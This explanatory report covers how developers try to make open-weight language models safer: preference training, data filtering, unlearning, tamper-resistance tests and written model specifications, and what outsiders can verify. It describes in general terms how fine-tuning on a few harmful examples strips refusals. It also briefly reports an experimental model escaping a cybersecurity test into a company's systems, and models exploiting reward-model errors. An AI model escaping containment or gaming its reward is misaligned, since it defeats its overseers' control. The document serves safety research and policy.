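# How developers make open-weight language models safer beyond human-feedback training, and what outsiders can verify

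## What open weights change about safety and about checking it

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Examples are Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Their developers try to make them safe by filtering the training data, training the models on written guidelines, attacking them before release, auditing their own work and attaching terms of use. Developers use much the same methods on closed models, which stay on the developer's servers. Publishing the parameters changes how well each method holds up and who can check the result.

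A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it uses to turn input text into output text. Training sets them in two stages. In pretraining, the model adjusts its weights to predict what comes next across trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words). Post-training adjusts the same weights further so that the model answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that most of a model's core knowledge comes from pretraining and is hard to remove afterwards.

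People often call open-weight models "open source", but that overstates how much developers release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training code and data. Fully open releases, which include the weights, training data, code and training records, are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. But it also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

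Hugging Face, a central site for publishing models, hosts more than three million public ones, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's own figures. According to the same figures, the leading open models reach scores comparable to those of the best closed models two to five months later. Mozilla estimates the gap at about four months. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may therefore appear in a downloadable one within half a year.

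### What human feedback does and leaves open

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to steer a model during post-training. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They compare instead of grading because people find that easier than giving an absolute score, as *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) explains. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two scores matters:

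P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A lead of one point means a chance of about 73%. In the last step the developer trains the language model itself to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this step, and E is the average over prompts and over the answers π gives to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from π₀. It is the average, over π's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for the answer to π₀'s. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this drift, so π is trained on the score alone when β is zero and hardly changes when β is very large.

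The exact solution to this objective is a π that gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1, if an answer scores five points below a rival, its probability relative to the rival's falls by a factor of about 150. No answer with a finite score has its probability reduced to zero. Real training only approximates this solution, but RLHF tends to make a harmful answer rare without removing what the model would need to produce it.

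The formula also takes r as given, but r depends on the instructions that told annotators what "better" meant and on how the developer handled disagreements among them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses such disagreements in its chapter on RLHF. Nobody can determine from the finished weights what the instructions said or how disagreements were handled.

The reward model also scores prompts that no annotator saw. It extrapolates these scores, and the language model learns to exploit the ones that are wrong, a problem that *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists among the method's well-documented limitations. The divergence penalty contains the damage by keeping the language model near its starting point, but it doesn't correct the scores. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning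 from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" for that reason, and adds that some recent training of reasoning models drops it.

For open weights, the bigger gap is probably durability. The objective scores the answers that π gives now and doesn't reward a model for still refusing after further training (fine-tuning), which anyone who downloads the weights can do. A small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. An attacker doesn't need to collect these examples, because the model will write them when prompted. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also weaken refusals unintentionally.

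### Four consequences of release

A company that serves a model on its own servers can add filters that read each request and answer and block either one. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave those filters out. Casper and colleagues think such filters are well worth publishing alongside a model but trivial to disable. Alibaba and IBM both publish companion models that filter in this way, which protect users who choose to run them. DeepSeek accepts this limitation in the risk policy it published on 3 December 2026. The business journalist 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the guardrails on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights.

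Users can also alter the weights, which can remove the refusals the model learned in training. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for people without that skill to download. They also argue that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that, at the frontier, the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Smaller models need less of both, so this barrier offers less protection against their misuse.

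Releasing the weights also limits the developer's ability to monitor use. On its own service, a developer can ask users who they are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can't see how a copy is used on someone else's computer, or trace a particular misuse back to a source. Some monitoring is still possible because many people use open-weight models through hosting services, which can watch their own traffic. In August 2026, by Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models, had open weights. But if one host turns a user away, the user can go to another or download the weights.

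Finally, nobody can recall copies of open weights once people have downloaded them. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it reaches only the people who decide to switch.

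Closed models share some of these weaknesses. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, work on both kinds. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through a paid service, and Tse and colleagues note that this too can override its guardrails. But the closed model's developer can still respond by adding a filter, cutting off an account or withdrawing the model. The developer of an open-weight model has to rely on what the model did and didn't learn in training. Methods such as data filtering, which aims to stop a model from learning a dangerous subject, therefore matter more for open-weight models.

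### Testing without asking permission

Releasing the weights takes control away from the developer, but it also lets outsiders examine the model. Researchers can look for discrepancies between what the developer says and what the model does, study its internal workings, and attack it with the tools a real attacker would use. Tse and colleagues list all of these as benefits. Z.AI publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in these claims, but Casper and colleagues, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, describe much the same benefits. They give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

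Access to closed models is more uneven. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge doctoral student, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get. Hall also describes an incident from the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. The staff who investigated first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the staff turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Openness helped defenders in this case, but the same model would have been just as useful to an attacker with code to analyse.

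Researchers can test open weights themselves, but Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers offer them no consistent protection from legal action, and some even put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith safety testing. Avijit Ghosh, who leads technical AI policy research at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety also increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent receives. Testing the weights alone can therefore miss dangers that appear once somebody connects the model to files and tools.

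### Behaviour claims and process claims

What an outsider can check depends on the kind of claim the developer makes. A behaviour claim describes what the model does, for instance that it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. Anyone with the weights can test this by asking in many phrasings and languages, before and after fine-tuning. Such tests can disprove a claim more easily than confirm it, because a model that refuses a thousand prompts may still answer the next one. A second team can also repeat the first team's tests.

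A process claim is a statement about how the developer made or tested the model, such as which documents it removed, which training steps it ran, or who attacked the model and for how long. The weights result from this process but seldom reveal it. For example, if a downloaded model answers questions about dangerous viruses badly, the developer may have filtered the training data, the model may be too small to have learned the subject, or a later training step may have taught it to answer badly on a subject it had learned. The difference matters because undoing that later training is easier than teaching a model a subject it never learned. Tests can make some of these explanations less likely, but they will rarely narrow them to one.

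So outsiders mostly have to rely on what developers choose to write down about how they made a model. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, one from each of ten organisations. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences, and four did not mention it. The researchers warn that an omission does not prove a developer did nothing. Examining downloaded copies of those four models would give at most a hint either way. Özcan and colleagues see the same difficulty with the safety frameworks that companies publish, because outsiders cannot verify that a company follows its framework or that the framework works.

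Outsiders can check more of a developer's claims when a model is fully open, because they can search the published training data for documents the developer says it removed. They still have to trust that the published data is what the developer used. Cryptographic proofs of training are meant to verify this, but they currently require far too much computation for large models.

The following statement is invented, though its parts resemble things that developers do say:

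> We filtered dangerous biology from the training data, trained the model on our charter, red-teamed it and passed an internal audit.

A charter here is a document on how the model should behave, and red-teaming means deliberately trying to make the model behave harmfully. The sentence contains four claims.

| Words in the statement | What they assert | Kind of claim | Behaviour claim a reader may infer |
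|---|---|---|---|
| "filtered dangerous biology from the training data" | The developer decided what counts as dangerous biology and removed matching material before training | Process | The model cannot give useful help with dangerous biology |
| "trained the model on our charter" | A charter exists, and at least one training step used it | Process | The model behaves as the charter says |
| "red-teamed it" | Somebody attacked the model | Process | The model withstands attacks of that sort |
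| "passed an internal audit" | The developer's own organisation checked the model or its development against some criteria and found that it met them | Process | Depends on the criteria |

All four are process claims. None directly describes what the model does, and readers infer the behaviour claims in the last column. Process claims are usually hard to check, but the charter is partly an exception. If the developer publishes it, anyone can confirm that it exists and read it, though this doesn't show how it was used in training. The sentence also omits what the red-teaming found and the criteria for "passed".

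## Filtering training data and training against tampering

Of the four steps in that statement, filtering the training data has the best evidence of still working after release. Results from 2026 weakened the case for filtering, but defences added after pretraining have done worse in tests.

### Safe answers and pairs of answers

The simplest safety tuning is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts, writes a safe answer to each one (or has another model write it) and trains the model to reproduce the answers. For a prompt x and a safe answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

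−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the pretraining loss, computed only over the answer, and it requires no human ratings. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained chat models with 1.8 billion parameters on a mix of consumer health questions, each answered with a one-sentence refusal, and everyday instructions with normal answers. Without the normal answers, a model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

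Supervised fine-tuning only gives the model examples to copy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, also gives it examples to avoid. Each training example contains a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Human annotators can choose the preferred answer, as in RLHF, or another model can choose it using written guidelines. A developer can also automatically label a refusal as preferred and a harmful answer as rejected.

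DPO also does without a reward model. As the previous section explained, the exact solution to the RLHF objective gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled. Solving that for r gives β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss made of probabilities that the model itself can compute:

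L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Suppose the prompt asks how to make a poison, the preferred answer is a refusal, and β is 0.1. The numbers below are invented.

| Answer | Log-probability before training | After some training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (preferred) | −20 | −16 | +4 |
| Instructions (rejected) | −18 | −24 | −6 |

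Before training, the model is e² ≈ 7 times as likely to give the instructions as this refusal. Because π still equals π₀, both logarithms in the loss are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. After training, the bracket is 4 − (−6) = 10. Multiplying it by β gives 1, so the loss falls to −log σ(1), about 0.31. The refusal is now about 3,000 times as likely as the instructions.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. It would still be 0.31 if the log-probability of the refusal had fallen by 2 and that of the instructions by 12. Probability would then have shifted to other answers outside the comparison. In both cases the model still contains the chemistry knowledge, so DPO has the same weakness as RLHF once the weights are public.

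### How a filter works

To keep a model from learning a subject at all, the developer has to find the relevant documents among hundreds of millions. Running a good classifier over all of them is expensive, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, put a cheap test first. The researchers came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They wanted to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon, and used published dual-use science as a proxy for it. Their pipeline has four steps:

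1. **Screen.** A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. A simple program then searches every training document for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain fewer than two of them and go straight into the training set.
2. **Classify.** The rest go to a small text classifier, which the researchers had fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It estimates how likely it is that a document really deals with the unwanted subject and doesn't just share some of its vocabulary.
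3. **Remove.** Documents that score above a threshold drop out.
4. **Train.** The model starts from scratch on what is left, and sees a few documents twice so that it gets as much text as an unfiltered model.

The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 GPUs, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. But the two main filtered models didn't use the full pipeline. For the "strong filter", the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word search had flagged, removing 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final phase. For the "weak filter", they did the same in pretraining but used the classifier in the final phase, which cut the removals there to 5.0%. Both filters therefore removed many harmless documents, and the models' results mostly show what deliberate over-removal can achieve.

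Filtering training data precisely is harder than classifiers' test scores suggest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built six kinds of classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A large model prompted with a written definition of harmful content did best on their test documents, which were synthetic. But when the researchers added this classifier as a second stage on real pretraining data, the resulting model did slightly better on dangerous questions than one trained without filtering. A much smaller classifier worked better alone. It lowered accuracy on dangerous multiple-choice questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%, with no significant loss on the other tests. This removed a third of the model's margin over guessing, but that margin was small to begin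 with, and the researchers did not test whether fine-tuning restores the lost accuracy.

### What Deep Ignorance found

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They compared the models trained on filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data, and with copies of that unfiltered model that had post-training defences. One defence, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activity while harmless text leaves it unchanged. A second version combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway.

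The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on dual-use biology. A model can score 46% without knowing any biology by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the team kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the options alone. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, the team presented each option separately and checked which one the model assigned the highest probability.

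On the second version, the filtered models scored at about chance level. On the multiple-choice version, they scored well below the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more. The filtered models showed no apparent overall loss outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on biothreat-related text for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Kyle O'Brien (2026), one of the two lead authors, writes on the forum LessWrong that the filtered models could improve but stayed well below the unfiltered model. According to the paper, they resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training defences did. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biothreats, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

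The team expected that teaching the model false biology would add protection, so they had another model rewrite the dual-use documents with errors in them. Mixing these into the training data gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the fake documents still familiarised the models with biology enough to help them guess.

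### Where filtering falls short

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by writing 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and giving them to models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract, so the two defences complement each other. However, no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

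In 2025 the authors thought this gap mattered less than it might seem, because a person who can find the right document can also read it. In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that this reasoning relied too much on the chatbots of the time, and pointed out that people who already know how to code now get enormous help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. Similarly, an agent that can search, read and carry out long tasks is useful even to someone who has the documents. O'Brien now calls filtering insufficient on its own for open weights, and worries that the paper was too optimistic.

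The fine-tuning result itself is also disputed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that how fast a model relearns depends partly on properties of its weights that have nothing to do with what it knows. They prove that no measure of the information left in the weights can, by itself, guarantee slow relearning. They also retested the published Deep Ignorance models. After 293 updates, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the questions it was training on, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. When they accounted for those other properties, the filtered model reached 69.3%.

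They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance, which seems too strong for the evidence. On questions held out of training, the filtered model still scored lower, at 54% compared with 60%, although with three runs per model this gap is barely larger than the variation between runs. The retest was also far shorter than the original 10,000 steps. It does show that not all of the resistance in the original comparison can be attributed to missing knowledge.

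Filtering has also proved ineffective in one case, OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to a 2025 result cited by Casper and colleagues. They can't say why it failed there but succeeded in Deep Ignorance, because model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported looking into filtering, but the details of their methods and how well they work are not public.

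How well filtering works also depends on what is removed. According to Casper and colleagues, the evidence so far suggests that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can build a durable safeguard, but that filtering out very narrow scientific topics, or simpler tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, does not. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found them no more consistently resistant to fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering works better for scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. A model can be abusive without any precise knowledge, and may even need to have seen abuse to recognise it and respond well.

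### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents can remove harmless text along with a dangerous paragraph, or keep the dangerous paragraph because the page as a whole looks harmless. Rathi and Radford therefore classified individual tokens. Their best method replaced each medical token with a placeholder and left it out of the training loss. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model would have needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train the largest token-filtered model to predict medical text equally well. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filter had more effect on larger models. Token filtering did less damage to the neighbouring subject of biology for the same effect on medicine.

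Filtering out medical knowledge can also make it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions. In the refusal experiment described above, the model with token filtering refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary instructions. The model with document filtering, however, refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suspect that refusing is easy when the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. If so, the advantage would not carry over to toxicity, where the words are familiar.

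### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Most open-weight models already contain a great deal of knowledge that filtering would have kept out, and retraining them from scratch is expensive. Unlearning is meant to remove this knowledge after training. Some methods reverse ordinary training so that the model predicts text on the unwanted subject badly. Others change the model's internal activity. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a common baseline, pushes the activity that the unwanted subject produces towards a random pattern and keeps the rest as it was. Tse and colleagues write that, in practice, such techniques hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

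With tamper-resistant training, developers instead assume that someone will fine-tune the model, so they try to make that fine-tuning slow or unproductive. For example, they can simulate an attacker during training and adjust the weights so that the attacker makes little progress. But they can simulate only some attacks, and a real attacker may try others. The training can also harm the model. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known method, TAR, out of their comparison because earlier tests had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities.

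Developers have often reported that these defences hold for thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps, according to *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tools for testing them. The UK AI Security Institute says that dozens of training examples can undo current methods in minutes. Part of the gap arises because each paper chooses its own attacks and its own measure of success. To make results comparable, *TamperBench* runs nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. A team that designs both the defence and the attack also has an incentive to stop looking for weaknesses once the defence holds.

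### What a number of steps is worth

A step is one update of the weights on one batch of text. Batch sizes differ between studies (Deep Ignorance used about 30,000 tokens), so "several hundred steps" may mean much more text in one paper than in another.

Training steps are also cheap. The 10,000-step runs took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. Assuming such a GPU rents for $2 to $3 an hour, a run costs roughly $70 to $100, and 300 steps cost $2 or $3. Filtering's tenfold advantage is real progress for research, but it raises the computing bill only from a few dollars to about $100 at most. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost.

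They think the need for suitable data is the better obstacle. They estimate that a good fine-tuning set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000. Text on real weapons would presumably be harder to get than their harmless proxy. Filtering has an advantage over refusal training here because a filtered model can't write the harmful examples for the attacker. But the obstacle lasts only until somebody shares a suitable dataset or an already altered model.

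The cost also rises with model size. The $100 figure is for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the largest open-weight models are hundreds of times bigger. A step count is therefore most useful for ranking defences on the same model under the same attack. Judging whether a defence would stop a particular person requires knowing whether that person lacks money, data or skill.

### Results from 2026 at larger scale

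The best evidence on scale still comes from fairly small models. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with a form of unlearning during pretraining itself. They also used medicine as the stand-in subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, and after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step on the most medical of the removed documents that made the model worse at predicting them. Then they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For models with about one billion parameters, this took the following amounts of text:

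| Defence | Medical tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20× |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at one billion, and general performance barely declined. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. At the batch size used in Deep Ignorance, that is about 70 training steps, and the 0.10 million tokens for document filtering is about three.

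The filter in *Deep Ignorance* lasted 10,000 steps, but the two studies define recovery differently, and how durable a filter appears depends heavily on that definition. Glarou and Jaggi test when a model predicts medical prose as well as an unfiltered one, which it may do by picking up vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues test whether it can answer questions on dangerous biology. The unfiltered model in *DETER* was also trained on far less text than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, so it was probably easier to match.

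It is also unclear whether durability improves with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining computation, to recover the filtered subject. Models treated with RMU showed the same trend and lost resistance faster. So although a larger filtered model starts further behind an unfiltered one, it may need relatively less fine-tuning to catch up.

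Filtering may also fall short in models of DNA and proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) recounts that the developers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data, and that those of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning can sometimes restore such knowledge quickly, and that the model may already contain signs of it before any fine-tuning.

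Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is by far the largest filtered language model among these cases. Moonshot places it in the three-trillion-parameter class, over 400 times the size of the Deep Ignorance models. Moonshot announced the model on 24 October 2026, saying that it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and would publish the weights by 4 November, according to Reuters (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Reuters story, reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments, and tried to keep general programming skill intact. It also reports that the model scored 81% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without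 these measures. The model still beat Moonshot's previous one.

O'Brien considers that a weak result. Hacking ability is hard to filter out because a model that understands how programs work already has much of what it needs to break them. Casper and colleagues list such entangled abilities among the open questions about filtering. Moonshot also measured the 9.5-point drop itself, before anyone had fine-tuned the model, so the figure doesn't show how much of the drop fine-tuning would reverse.

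## Written guidelines for the model and how training uses them

Filtering limits what a model knows, while most other safety training shapes how the model uses its knowledge. Developers increasingly base that training on a written specification, sometimes called a constitution, charter or model spec. The document affects the weights only once the developer turns it into training examples, usually with the help of another language model. The best-known methods for this are constitutional AI, deliberative alignment and character training.

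### From a sentence to a training pair

One clause of the Swiss AI Charter, the specification for the Swiss model Apertus, asks the AI to present information neutrally, "with facts separated from advocacy". Suppose a user asks how to vote in a referendum on a new motorway, and the model recommends a yes vote and gives its reasons. (The example is invented.)

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in December 2022, in a paper by Bai and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) summarises it as a supervised phase followed by reinforcement learning. With the motorway question, it would go like this:

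1. The developer shows the model its answer together with the clause and asks what is wrong. The model replies that the answer argues for one side.
2. The model rewrites the answer. The new version gives the cost and the route, then the arguments of each side, and recommends nothing.
3. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to give the rewritten answer to the bare question.
4. The model writes two answers to another question. An AI judge reads both alongside a principle from the constitution and picks the one that fits it better.
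5. Reinforcement learning then uses the judge's choices as RLHF uses those of human annotators.

The clause has now produced two training examples that don't contain its wording: a question with a model answer, and a pair of answers with one marked as preferred.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers developed for reasoning models, teaches the model to think about the policy before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how developers make the training data. They sort prompts into safety categories and give each prompt x, together with the policy s for its category, to a capable reasoning model. That model writes a chain of thought c and a response r. The model in training then learns to produce both from the prompt alone, by minimising

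−log π(c, r | x)

For the motorway question, c might note that the guidelines call for separating facts from advocacy, so the response should not make a recommendation. The policy s influenced c and r but does not appear in the formula, so the model can reach a low loss only by storing the substance of the policy in its weights. OpenAI's original version also uses reinforcement learning, with a judge model that can read the policy.

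In OpenAI's version, the same model writes the examples and learns from them. Other teams have a stronger model write examples for a weaker one, and the 2026 paper found that larger teacher models wrote safer examples. A model can also learn rules that its own developer didn't write. *STAR-1* (2025) combined eight safety categories with the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, then matched the combined policies to 41,000 instructions as raw material for such training.

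When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it said it had used deliberative alignment to teach the models to refuse unsafe prompts and had aimed to align them with its Model Spec. It did not release the training examples, so only OpenAI knows which policy texts it used in training.

Character training concerns traits, such as candour or warmth, more than decisions about particular kinds of request. *Open Character Training* (2025) tried it with eleven personas on three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The researchers wrote a constitution for each persona by hand, then generated pairs of preferred and rejected answers for direct preference optimisation. Finally, they generated text in which the model reflects on its own character, and fine-tuned the model on it. In the motorway case, the constitution might describe an assistant that enjoys helping people make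 up their own minds. The even-handed answer would then be preferred and the plea for a yes vote rejected.

All of these methods work after pretraining, so on open weights their results are probably about as easy to undo as other learned refusals.

### How the Apertus team used its charter

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of how a specification was used to train an open model. The model, also called Apertus, is fully open and comes from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its charter has eleven articles, each with three to nine numbered clauses, and fills a little over two pages.

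The team used the charter in training only for prompts on controversial topics, meaning those that involve moral, political, social or cultural values. An existing reward model scored the answers to all other prompts. So the charter's article on preventing harm influenced this stage only when a harmful request also counted as controversial.

For controversial topics, the team gave Alibaba's Qwen3-32B the whole charter, a question and an answer, and told it to rate the answer from 1 to 9 without explanation. The score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen gave each one. If Qwen put 10% on 6, 60% on 7 and 30% on 8, the answer would score 7.2. Qwen then compared the five best answers in pairs to refine their order.

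Training used the ranks and not the raw scores. Each answer received a value q, the share of ten reference answers that scored no higher. The objective has the same form as the one for RLHF, with q in place of r, so its exact solution again multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(q/β) and rescales. After an adjustment for length, β averaged about 0.03. From the team's formula, that gives these targets:

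| Share of reference answers that score no higher (q) | Factor applied to the answer's old probability |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | about 33 |
| 0.9 | about 1.2 |
| 0.7 | about 0.0015 |

Actual training moves Apertus only part of the way to these targets, but the targets show that the method favours the few answers Qwen ranks highest. Apertus therefore learned the Swiss charter as interpreted by Qwen, a Chinese model. The team checked Qwen's judging by having it make good answers worse step by step and testing whether its scores fell. This shows that Qwen can recognise a worse answer, but not that its scores reflect the charter as its Swiss authors understand it.

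The team also asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Excluding neutral replies, agreement averaged 97.3% across the articles and was at least 92.6% for each. Hernández-Cano and colleagues take this as a sign that the charter captures shared Swiss values. But few people anywhere would object to clear answers or respectful language, and the respondents judged the principles without seeing how they would change a chatbot's answers. They also ranked the article on collective decision-making, which draws most directly on Swiss political tradition, relatively low in importance.

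### Who publishes a specification

OpenAI's Model Spec is much longer, at about 28,000 words by the Future of Life Institute's count in 2025. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose changes and that dozens of people have written parts of it. Each rule has an authority level. Users and developers can't override hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, but they can change defaults such as tone. OpenAI writes the document mainly for people and usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. It uses different techniques to train different behaviours in the Spec, and deliberately omits the exact training methods from the document.

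Anthropic's Claude models are closed, but the company published a long constitution for them on 22 January 2026 and says it uses the document in training. The previous public version, from 2023, was a list of 58 short principles from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute complained that nobody outside the company knew whether that list still applied.

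Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* mentions "our model spec" once, when reporting that the testing company Scale AI looked for violations of it before release. It does not quote the spec or describe any role for it in training, and the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) does not mention a spec.

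| Specification | Author | Is the text public? | Stated role in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Charter, August 2025 | Swiss AI Initiative | Yes | An AI judge used it to score answers on controversial topics |
| OpenAI Model Spec, first version 2024 | OpenAI staff, with public feedback | Yes, with past versions | OpenAI trains towards it, by several methods |
| Claude's constitution, January 2026 | Anthropic | Yes | Anthropic uses it in training |
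| Inkling's model spec | Thinking Machines Lab, by its own description | The two release documents only mention it | None stated |

Most developers of open-weight models have not published an equivalent. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no detailed specification for DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max or Meta's Llama, or for the closed models of Google DeepMind and xAI. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a later post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan counts only OpenAI and Anthropic as having published one, overlooking Apertus. Google DeepMind published rules for an experimental chatbot, Sparrow, in 2022, but Chan considers it unclear whether they apply to the company's current models.

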